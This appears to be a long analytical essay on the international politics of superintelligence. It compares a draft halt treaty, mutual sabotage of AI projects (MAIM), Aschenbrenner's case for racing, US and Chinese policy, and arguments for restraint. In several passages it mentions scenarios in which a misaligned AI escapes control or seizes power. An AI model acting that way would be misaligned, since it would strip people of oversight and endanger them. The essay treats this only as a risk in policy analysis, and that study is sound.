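*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its governing council. The main limits are on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. The ban is strict enough to rule out training models like DeepSeek-R1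 and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from 2025 that took roughly four and five times the permitted maximum. People could keep using existing models, but any set of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be kept at a monitored site.

The treaty would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues dislike this but think it unavoidable, because the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, a run at the lower threshold, which needs no approval, would match what a run at the upper threshold produces now in a little over four years. A single discovery could also have a large effect, and they cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills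 to do the restricted research, so governments could monitor it through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work.

Once someone has trained an AI that can do much of AI research by itself, limits on training are no longer enough, and inspectors would also have to control how people run existing models. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before that point. Since they wrote in November 2025, Anthropic has come to rely heavily on an unreleased model for its own coding, so governments that adopted the draft today would probably need the more intrusive controls.

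A halt would also have to cover nearly every country. Scher and colleagues estimated that if only America paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They expect most states to join in return for security and access to AI for permitted uses, and they propose sanctions on those that refuse. If a country still worked towards superintelligence, coalition members could disrupt that work by other means, which is milder wording than Yudkowsky's but would still allow the air strike he suggested.

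The halt would last until AI was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which might take decades. The conditions for lifting it might include several years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work for superintelligence, and a single, internationally monitored project to build it. Scher and colleagues think racing is worse than a halt, though they acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections might expose secrets, and that governments could abuse their new surveillance powers.

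They also concede that the political will does not exist yet. The idea has public support, however. In the 2026 version of the paper, Scher and colleagues cite a late-2025 statement in which tens of thousands of people called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* renewed the call in 2026, after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

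### Law, consent and how the standoff would end

The United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force, except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the authority of the Security Council. Training an AI model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits the bid for superintelligence better. In their view, a bid for total dominance can count as an act of war, and a state that sabotages it is defending itself. They expect norms to shift as governments understand the danger, and compare this to nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

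That is an argument about what the law should become. Hendrycks and Khoja also describe MAIM as pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But sabotaging a project that is months away from producing a weapon would be preventive rather than pre-emptive, which is much harder to justify as self-defence. The legal status of quiet cyber operations is less clear, because lawyers disagree about how much damage an operation must do to count as a use of force.

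A treaty would make enforcement easier to justify, at least among its members, since each would have agreed to the rules and to the penalties for breaking them. The Security Council could also authorise force against a violator if no permanent member vetoed it. But the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, could each veto action against themselves, so this route would work only against smaller countries.

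A treaty does not normally bind countries that refuse to join it. One commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum repost of Yudkowsky's article objected that he was proposing to attack countries whether or not they had signed up. Scher and colleagues argue that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere, so a halt cannot depend on every country's consent. Adopting their draft would still mean asking the rest of the world to give up a powerful technology under rules that two governments largely control. MAIM doesn't require anyone's consent, but it leaves the main rivals equally exposed to sabotage.

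The two proposals also end differently. Under MAIM, AI development would continue, slowly and in view of rivals, until states trusted their inspections enough to stop relying on sabotage. In Delaney's version, the United States and China would gradually reach superintelligence together. Under a halt, frontier development would stop until the conditions for restarting it were met.

Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, rate the risks of war and of losing control of AI as low under a halt. Under mutual sabotage, they rate the risk of war as high and the risk of losing control as medium. Their low rating for war fits a halt that nearly everyone has accepted, but a coalition that had to bomb a nuclear-armed country to enforce the halt would face much the same danger as a state carrying out a MAIM threat. Barnett and Scher hope that mutual sabotage, if it arises, will give way to an agreed halt.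 *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes combining the two approaches by giving an international body control over compute while leaving its members able to sabotage AI projects.

### Would delay be enough to deter?

The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubted that AI sabotage could deter in the same way, partly because retaliation would be less reliable and attacks harder to trace. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. A developer that expects its project to fail has a reason not to start, even if it never learns who would sabotage it. This is a good answer, but it makes MAIM depend heavily on how well sabotage works.

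Abecassis thinks sabotage would only delay a bid for superintelligence. Developers watch training closely and can return to a copy of the model saved before the damage. Even Stuxnet, by the estimate Abecassis uses, affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. A state that hopes to dominate the world, or fears that its rival will, might accept a delay. To deter it, the rival would have to threaten things other than the AI project. Theorists call this deterrence by punishment, as opposed to deterrence by denial, which works by making the project likely to fail. Punishment carries a greater risk of escalation.

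Rehman and colleagues add that a state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, just as it would in an attack, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race, because that state would have to spend heavily on protection, might choose less dangerous methods of development, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. The losses also differ if the threat covers only a recursion. A state that complied could keep its ordinary AI industry, while one that was attacked might lose the data centres that serve its customers.

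Delay may also matter more than the critics think. Sabotage that set American laboratories back six months would remove most of their average seven-month lead over Chinese ones.

How reliable sabotage must be to deter a state depends on what that state expects if it holds back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bid for superintelligence costs 10, is worth 100 if it succeeds, and is sure to succeed unless sabotaged. If a state that held back would get nothing because its rival would win, the bid is worthwhile at any chance of success above 10%, so sabotage would have to work more than 90% of the time to deter it. If both sides would hold back and share a future worth 60 to each, the bid is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above 70%, so sabotage that worked slightly more than 30% of the time would be enough. Imperfect sabotage can therefore deter a state that believes its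 rival is also holding back, which makes inspection as important to MAIM as the means of attack.

One critic of MAIM calls the lure of superintelligence the "jackpot jinx". Nobody expects to gain much from a nuclear war, but the first state to build superintelligence might gain almost without limit. The critic gives the prize an infinite value, so racing always beats cooperation. This assumption is too strong, because it implies that no penalty, including nuclear war, could deter a state with any chance of winning. A large finite prize is a more serious problem for MAIM. If the prize in the example rises to 1,000 and the shared future is still worth 60, sabotage has to reduce the chance of success to 7%. But if AI is that valuable, a shared future with AI should be worth more as well. If the shared future is worth 600, sabotage only has to reduce the chance of success to 61%.

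### Vague thresholds

A threat works best if the other side knows what would trigger it. Abecassis doubts that MAIM can meet this condition, because AI capabilities tend to advance together. A model that is better at programming will usually be better at AI research too, whether or not its developer wanted that. Developers cannot reliably predict how capable a new model will be, and they can improve it considerably after initial training. The share of AI research done by machines will also probably rise gradually, so a state could approach a recursion in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack.

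Drawing the line at a recursion also leaves little time to respond. Abecassis cites the view that it could move too fast for a rival to identify it and act, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. If an AI escaped control, threats might no longer work. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky, in *We're all going to die?* (2026), notes that deterrence requires the capacity to hurt, and doubts that what scholars know about deterring states would apply to an AI. A MAIM threat therefore has to change a government's behaviour while that government still controls its AI.

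Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threshold need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive, but no enemy has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. Similarly, Delaney writes that Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but that the uncertainty still discourages incursions.

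In both of these cases, though, the defender would know when something had happened, because a power cut or a jet in its airspace is hard to miss. A laboratory can hand over more of its research to AI without any outward sign, a problem that AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* discusses. Inspection would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand it. Abecassis finds this circular, because the threat is supposed to get a state access to the project, but the state would already need that access to know when to carry out the threat.

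He proposes drawing the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large numbers in data centres. Other countries can detect these activities more easily, and disrupting them would stop dangerous AI well before anyone built it. But this would delay some of AI's benefits, and governments would have to threaten an existing industry whose products have many ordinary uses. The change would bring MAIM closer to MIRI's proposed treaty, which also relies on controlling chips.

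### Early strikes and threats nobody believes

Rehman and colleagues worry that a government with poor intelligence might attack too soon. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a related danger. If one state has secretly broken into another's systems, the victim may enter a crisis without knowing how vulnerable it is, and both may expect to win. Covert sabotage, which MAIM places near the bottom of its escalation ladder because it seems less provocative, could create this false confidence.

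Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They add that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. The bargaining theory of war supports them on this, since a rapid shift in power is dangerous whatever doctrine governments adopt. But a doctrine of sabotage encourages governments to prepare attacks and to suspect their rivals of doing the same, so they could mistake an ordinary power failure at a data centre for a rival's first attack.

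The opposite risk is that nobody believes the threat. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, and that the United States might dismiss another. A government threatened with sabotage could also try to deter it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a proposal by Baum and colleagues in which rival AI powers coexist because each threatens to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. If the United States credibly adopted such a policy, China would have more reason to hesitate before carrying out a MAIM threat.

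In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth compares the AI race to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The comparison fits a contest over sabotage well, because the racing state hopes its rival will not dare to attack, the rival hopes the state will stop, and each gains by appearing more reckless. MAIM's supporters rely on an escalation ladder to make such a contest safer, since a state can show it is serious by starting with small attacks. If those have no effect, it still has to choose between a more dangerous attack and giving up.

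### Can the standoff settle down?

MAIM is stable only if a state expects to be attacked if it races and left alone if it does not. A country that expects sabotage either way gains little by holding back. The second condition fails in Root's basic model, where the two countries sabotage each other regardless.

Wargames provide a little evidence that this could happen. Abecassis reports that in two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both sides kept developing AI, but more slowly, and the situation was fairly stable. Abecassis had never seen a game in which sabotage, or even military strikes, stopped AI development. The result looks more like a long campaign of harassment than mutual restraint, though Abecassis calls the sample limited, and players do not face real consequences.

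Hendrycks and Khoja hope to prevent this by linking each level of sabotage to specific conduct and by letting states verify what their rivals are doing. A government could then avoid sabotage by holding back. This seems the right remedy, but a stable form of MAIM would then need much of the same cooperation as a treaty.

Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the likely saboteur. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, there is a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happens, there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates give about a 25% chance that all three happen.

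| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose nearly all its power | 30% |
| China expects it, but does not delay American AI by six months | 28% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States does not back down | 17% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States backs down | 25% |

These are one analyst's guesses, and the total is sensitive to them. If each step had an 80% chance, MAIM would succeed about half the time. The steps also affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. The 17% is the most worrying figure in the table, because a war over AI would be most likely to start from that outcome. The outcome would not necessarily lead to war, since the United States might simply move its work to better-protected sites.

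Whether a 25% chance of success is attractive depends on the alternatives. Delaney suggests comparing a nuclear war that grows out of sabotage, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race to superintelligence that China does not try to stop. Someone who thinks AI alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept a real risk of war to get one. Someone who thinks alignment is manageable, or who would strongly prefer a future led by the United States to one shared with China, would want American data centres protected and any sabotage punished. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, who co-wrote the RAND commentary, later rejected threats of preventive war in favour of mutual restraint and resilience.

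## The case for getting ahead and using the lead

Some strategists expect someone to build superintelligence despite any threats from rivals. They therefore want the United States and its allies to build it first and use the lead to protect themselves and set rules for everyone else, rather than have the leading states hold each other back.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for getting ahead and using the lead in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. Some of its technical detail is out of date, but it shaped how Americans talk about competing with China over AI. Aschenbrenner later founded an investment fund that bets on AI progress, so he now has a financial stake in his forecast.

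### Aschenbrenner's argument

The argument begins with an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems take over AI research and soon produce superintelligence. Whoever controlled it would have the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best humans in those fields, and could put them to work on weapons.

Aschenbrenner thinks advanced AI could produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. He illustrates the effect with the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had roughly as many troops and tanks as Iraq but technology that was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. If AI produced ten years of progress every year, a lead of two or three years could give a country the same advantage. Automated factories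 would increase that advantage by making enormous quantities of drones and missile interceptors.

By the same arithmetic, the seven-month lead that Epoch AI measures today would equal about six years of ordinary progress. That would be useful in a war but is much smaller than the coalition's advantage. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of a few months could still be decisive if AI improved fast enough, because one side might have superhuman systems while the other had only human-level ones.

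A nuclear-armed country can normally deter an enemy with better conventional forces, so Aschenbrenner's most important claim is that superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence too. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage the weapons, and factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile that survived. Nobody has built any of this. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that science may have limits and that practical obstacles could slow things down, but he thinks a decisive advantage would not require far-fetched technology.

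Aschenbrenner then argues that democracies have to build superintelligence first. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police, who might refuse an order. A dictator with obedient robots and near-perfect surveillance would not need them, and could stay in power indefinitely. Aschenbrenner does not claim to know which values are right, but he wants people to remain able to discover and correct their mistakes, and thinks a permanent dictatorship would end that. This is a good reason to fear a Chinese monopoly on superintelligence, but also a reason to fear an American one, since an elected leader with the same robots could refuse to leave office.

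This is urgent only if China can compete. Aschenbrenner expected it to make enough adequate chips, build power stations faster than the United States, and steal whatever else it needed from poorly guarded American laboratories. So far he seems to have overestimated China's chip production. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading chip designer, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. He was more accurate about copying, although the copying that has attracted most attention is distillation rather than theft of model weights.

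### Why a lead might make AI safer

Aschenbrenner also defends the race on safety grounds. Developers may need to slow down at a critical moment, perhaps for six months, to make sure they can control a much more capable system. A two-year lead would give them time to do so, but if they were only two months ahead, they would probably press on for fear of losing.

Anthropic makes a similar argument and wants to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It adds that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of last year. Carnegie Endowment (2026), a paper on how democracies can compete in building data centres, argues that authoritarian governments are more likely to silence dissent and hide failures, so the risk of catastrophic accidents would be higher if they led the AI race.

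The argument makes clear how large a lead would be enough, but the United States' lead is far smaller. A six-month pause today would use up almost all of its seven-month lead. Supporters therefore need a way to make the lead much larger, and they have to assume that whoever holds it will use some of it for safety instead of trying to extend it.

Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty would hold, so he doesn't expect one to provide the same breathing space. The arms control agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. If a few months' lead in AI could be decisive, however, a government that cheated might come to dominate the others before they could react. He thinks the temptation to cheat would be too strong, and that each side would know the other felt it.

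### The deal he would offer China

Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. He models the deal on the help the United States gave other countries with civilian nuclear power in return for their not building bombs.

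He hopes the offer would also discourage a last-ditch attack on Western AI projects. But the offer has a commitment problem, since China would have to trust the promise just as it lost the means of enforcing it. In an example with invented numbers, the deal is worth 50 to China if Washington keeps its word and 5 if it does not, while trying to wreck the American project is worth 20. China should then accept only if it thinks Washington has a better than one in three chance of keeping its word. If the American project is easier to wreck, so that trying is worth 35, the chance has to be better than two in three.

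The nuclear precedent also supports Aschenbrenner's deal less than it seems to, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty let China and four other countries keep their nuclear weapons. His deal would ask China to accept that another country could disarm it. The United States could make the offer more attractive by giving China something hard to take back, such as a share of the computing power or a say in how the system was run. But it would then no longer have the complete dominance that he thinks safety requires.

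### American policy

According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, three ideas became popular in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got it first would gain lasting dominance. Together they implied that the United States had to do everything it could to stop China from getting it first. The case for a race depends on all three. If AGI is decades away, arrives gradually, or gives its owner only an ordinary advantage, a government can wait and see.

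In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. This was the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The commission proposed funding and multi-year contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to ensure the project got national priority, as MeriTalk reported. The commission defined AGI as AI that equals or beats people at every kind of mental task, a higher bar than most definitions set.

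The comparison suggests more government control than the commission asked for. In the original Manhattan Project, the US Army ran secret sites and controlled what the scientists could publish. The commission's programme would mostly have paid private companies to go faster. The comparison is also a reason to check how hard the other side is racing, because the German bomb project turned out to be far behind.

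Congress has not created the programme. In November 2025 President Trump compared his Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to speed up scientific research with AI, not to build AGI. Private companies still develop America's frontier models.

The US government nevertheless describes AI as a race to be won. The White House called its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*, and in it Trump described "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a national security imperative. David Sacks, formerly his chief adviser on AI, put the US lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", a remark quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

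The government's actions are less consistent. It allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. *Sharper* (2026), a digest from the Center for a New American Security, calls this a threat to a key American advantage. The day after Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, he said that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and his Treasury secretary said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, as jacquesthibs reports in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). A government that believed every month might decide its survival would be unlikely to sell its rival better chips. Washington seems to want commercial success and room for diplomacy as well as a lead.

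### How Beijing describes the contest

Chinese official documents also treat AI as a source of national power. The State Council's 2017 AI plan called AI a new focus of international competition and set the goal of leading the world by 2030. The 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", meaning war in which AI does much of the sensing, planning and fighting. It also expressed Aschenbrenner's fear from the position of the country that is behind, saying that China's armed forces lagged far behind the world's best and that a widening technological gap put the country's security at risk.

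China's diplomats present its aims as defensive. In a 2021 position paper for the United Nations, they urged countries not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI, arguing that this could cause miscalculation and upset the strategic balance. Such restraint would benefit a country that is behind, and China has continued to prepare its own forces for AI. According to Anthropic, the Chinese military already buys commercial Chinese models, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic also says Chinese strategists hope AI will let their military catch up with American forces and then overtake them.

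Beijing says the American chip controls abuse national security arguments to protect American dominance. In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "containment, encirclement and suppression". He has responded by pushing for self-reliance, and at a meeting of the Party leadership in April 2025 he called for China to master advanced chips and basic software for itself. But Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* points out that China cannot yet make enough good chips and that its companies still depend on American designs. This dependence gives Washington leverage, and from it Beijing can already see what living with an American monopoly on a more important technology would be like.

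Aschenbrenner's essay would look alarming from Beijing because it describes how the United States could destroy another country's nuclear forces without taking many casualties, and it names China as the main adversary. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, so it has more to fear from any technology that could find and destroy them. Cyberattack is a more immediate worry. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model, a Chinese security analyst compared China to someone still sharpening swords while the other side had set up a Gatling gun. The Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that the major powers mistrust each other so much that one could easily mistake an AI-related cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

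It is less clear that China is racing to AGI. The Wire China finds no sign of major Chinese investment in a Manhattan-style project and describes a policy focused on getting AI into wide use. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that shortages and official priorities have pushed Chinese developers to compete in ways other than building the most capable model. In testimony to the commission that had proposed a US Manhattan-style project, Lohn (2026) warned Americans not to assume that China shares their fixation on frontier AI.

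That may be changing. Zhipu, one of China's leading AI companies, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and in November 2026 the Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. The journal did not call for a slowdown, and some readers took the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. An article on China-US Focus describes AGI as a strategic asset that markets alone cannot deliver, and calls for the state to coordinate the work without choosing the technology. In a 2026 speech, Xi presented China as the leader of a new global AI order. *Red Kraken*, a report on a cyberwar exercise by the American think tank CSIS, treats that speech as a declaration that China means to dominate the United States.

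If Washington races because it expects China to, Beijing may conclude that it has to race after all, which would be another example of the security dilemma. An American lead could create the competitor that Aschenbrenner warned of, though China might also become one eventually without feeling pressure to hurry.

### If China gets there first

In *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, August 2026), Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, considers what the United States should do if it loses the race to AGI. He assumes that AGI is close or already exists and goes through the choices each country would face. He is more cautious than Aschenbrenner about what AGI would be worth, since its owner would still have to turn it into wealth and military strength.

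Two of his nine recommendations attracted nearly all the attention. He proposed that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. Others are much less dramatic, such as opening diplomatic channels on AI with both allies and China, and tracking the chips and other inputs AGI would need.

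Stokes discusses several ways for the country that is behind to interfere. It could sabotage the leader's systems by infiltrating the sites or by cyberattack, which he thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. It could also destroy data centres with bombs and missiles, which he calls the most dangerous option, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. Stokes wants officials to examine this option, but the headline presents it as his recommendation. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) is more accurate, but it still makes the strikes sound like the main point of a report that is mostly about other things.

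Even so, the headlines had some basis. The *South China Morning Post* reported that the options Stokes discusses include striking before China has AGI, which would be a preventive attack. At an event on the report, he said that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency, among others, should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. An exercise might well show officials that they could not find the right buildings, or that China would hit back too hard. It might also leave them with a list of targets and a plan, and using an existing plan in a crisis would be easier than devising one.

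William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, told the newspaper that attacking data centres over how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness" and could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers. His objection applies most strongly to a preventive strike, because any war would certainly be dangerous, while the threat from the data centre would still be a guess. Stokes also recognises the danger of a general war, so they differ mainly over whether planning for a strike makes such a war more likely.

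The Chinese state newspaper Global Times went further in *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, which called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and argued that if any country can label a power grid or chip factory a strategic threat, none is safe. It also pointed to the close links between Stokes's think tank and the government, and suggested that his ideas might one day become policy. This is a reasonable worry for Chinese planners, whatever the newspaper's motives.

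Stokes writes about what a "laggard state" might do, and China is currently the laggard. If falling behind would justify the United States in preparing for strikes on Chinese data centres, Chinese planners could use his argument today to justify preparing for strikes on American ones.

Theft has some advantages over bombing. It kills nobody, China might not notice it, and it would give the United States a copy of the system instead of just delaying China by a few years. Stokes argues that China's own record of taking American technology would justify it. But he notes that American intelligence agencies have not for decades been organised to collect technological secrets, so they would have to prepare well in advance. Stealing might be unnecessary if a Chinese company published the weights, as most of them now do with their best models, but a government that thought it had AGI would probably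 stop that. Theft would also leave China with the original, so anyone who feared what a Chinese AGI could do, and not just the lead it gave China, would still want to sabotage it.

### Why the lead creates two motives

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead of China and wants to be two years ahead. It can gain the other 17 months by speeding up its own laboratories, slowing down China's, or both. If subsidies and new power stations stop producing results, sabotage starts to look like a substitute. Anthropic recommends only lawful measures, such as tighter chip controls, but its aim of a 12- to 24-month lead depends partly on holding China back.

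Aschenbrenner saw that the same logic could lead to violence. He expected the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous". In his last footnote, he explained that there would be a short period when one country had superintelligence but had not yet used it to build missile defences or drone swarms. Its rivals would have a strong reason to disable its data centres then, since it might be too late afterwards.

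The leading country would know this too, so it would want to turn its AI into weapons and defences as quickly as possible. That would shorten the period of danger and give its rivals less time to decide whether to attack. The leading country might also use its AI to break into their projects first, which a superhuman hacking system would be well suited to do. Such an attack would weaponise its own AI while suppressing a rival's.

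Part of this case depends on seeing AI as a race. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) argues in *Red Lines*, according to CNAS's summary, that Washington should worry about what Chinese systems can do rather than how far behind they are. On that view, getting further ahead would not help much, because a Chinese model that helps people carry out cyberattacks is just as harmful even if the best American model is two years ahead. The United States would still have a reason to restrict the Chinese model, so giving up the idea of a race weakens the motive to weaponise AI more than it weakens the motive to suppress it.

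## The case for restraint and resilience

A government that fears a rival's AI could also decline to seek dominance, promise not to attack, and focus on withstanding whatever happens. This is easier to recommend if war over AI is unlikely anyway. In a RAND study, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined when leaders might start such a war. They expect the pressure to attack to depend on what kind of shift in power leaders foresee, how well an attack would work, how much they would lose by attacking, and whether they think conflict is coming regardless. Conflict here includes extreme demands from a rival that has grown stronger, the fear behind the commitment problem.

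After examining three scenarios for preventive attack, they conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. This is plausible, since a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast, against a country that may soon be much stronger, whereas a state that already has AGI knows its value and can use it in the attack. If the United States won the race, the risk of war might therefore be highest when China was about to catch up, and the United States might be the one to attack.

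The risk also depends heavily on what leaders believe. Burdette and Demelash think it is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect these gains to come quickly and to last for whoever gets there first. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) offers some support for this. It reports that in a RAND exercise on how Washington should respond to the arrival of AGI, the participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Beliefs could also reduce the risk. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that such advantages are easy to overstate, and that leaders who recognise this have less reason for secrecy and haste.

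In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) concludes from the RAND study that telling leaders how powerful AI might become could make war more likely, but that keeping them in the dark seems crazy. Sabotage could also be likely even if war is not, because it can tempt a government that is much less sure of the danger than it would need to be to start a war.

### The Manhattan Trap

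Katzke and Futerman grant the main assumptions behind racing and argue that they count against it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed rivals.
2. States put their survival first and understand what superintelligence could do.
3. A state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence therefore has reason to risk war to stop it.
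4. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it, if that state lost control.
5. Even under control, such an AI would give the people in charge of it more power at home than democratic institutions could check.
6. So a race endangers the security and freedom it is supposed to protect, and states should prefer mutual restraint if they can trust each other to keep to it.

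Advocates of racing can't easily drop the claim that AI would bring a decisive military advantage, because without it there is much less reason to race. But if the claim is true, loss of control is also more likely. A decisive advantage requires very rapid improvement, because other states could build their own AI and keep up if progress were slow. Developers would find an AI hardest to control during such rapid improvement, and a race would leave them less time to try.

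Katzke and Futerman see three ways a state might race without much risk of war. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but the argument assumes that they do. The project might stay secret, but it would probably be too big to hide. Or its rivals might think they could still win, which requires a close race. The third is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who wants a two-year lead for the sake of safety, because China would realise from a lead that long that it was going to lose. A close race would give China less reason to attack but leave everyone little time for safety.

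The trap looks weaker if Burdette and Demelash are right that war is unlikely, but the implications for racing depend on why leaders would hold back. If they would do so because an attack would probably fail or have unacceptable consequences, a state could race with less fear of war, and the main arguments against racing would be loss of control and the concentration of power. Leaders who would hold back because they do not expect AI to be decisive have little reason to race either.

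### When holding back pays

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is against the interests of even the likely winner. It lists five ways in which powerful AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. A misaligned AI could seize power, or the people controlling an aligned one could use it to dominate the world. Fear of AGI could cause a preventive war. A series of smaller disruptions could weaken society until it collapsed. Competitive pressure could lead people to hand over more and more decisions to AI, until they no longer controlled their own institutions.

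They argue that these dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to deal with the rest. To illustrate with an invented figure, if each had a 5% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. They are probably not fully independent, because takeover, misuse and preventive war all become less likely if AI never gets powerful enough to dominate anyone. Still, a government that solved alignment would face the risks of misuse and war.

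Supporters of racing argue that slower AI development would also slow safety research, because researchers may learn more about alignment by studying more capable systems and may need those systems to do some of the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge this argument but think a race would undermine safety research by pushing developers to trade caution for speed.

Advocates of restraint reject the idea that a government must race because its rival will, since a government can influence its rival's choice. The usual view treats that choice as fixed. It describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. On these numbers, a country scores higher by racing whatever its rival does.

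Suppose China can see what the United States is doing. If the United States races, China certainly will too, but if the United States holds back, China might do the same. Racing is worth 2 to the United States. Holding back is worth 3 if China also holds back and 0 otherwise, so it is the better choice as long as the chance that China races anyway is below one in three. This calculation leaves out the added dangers of a race. If China would race regardless, holding back is a mistake, so a government considering restraint needs good evidence about its rival's plans.

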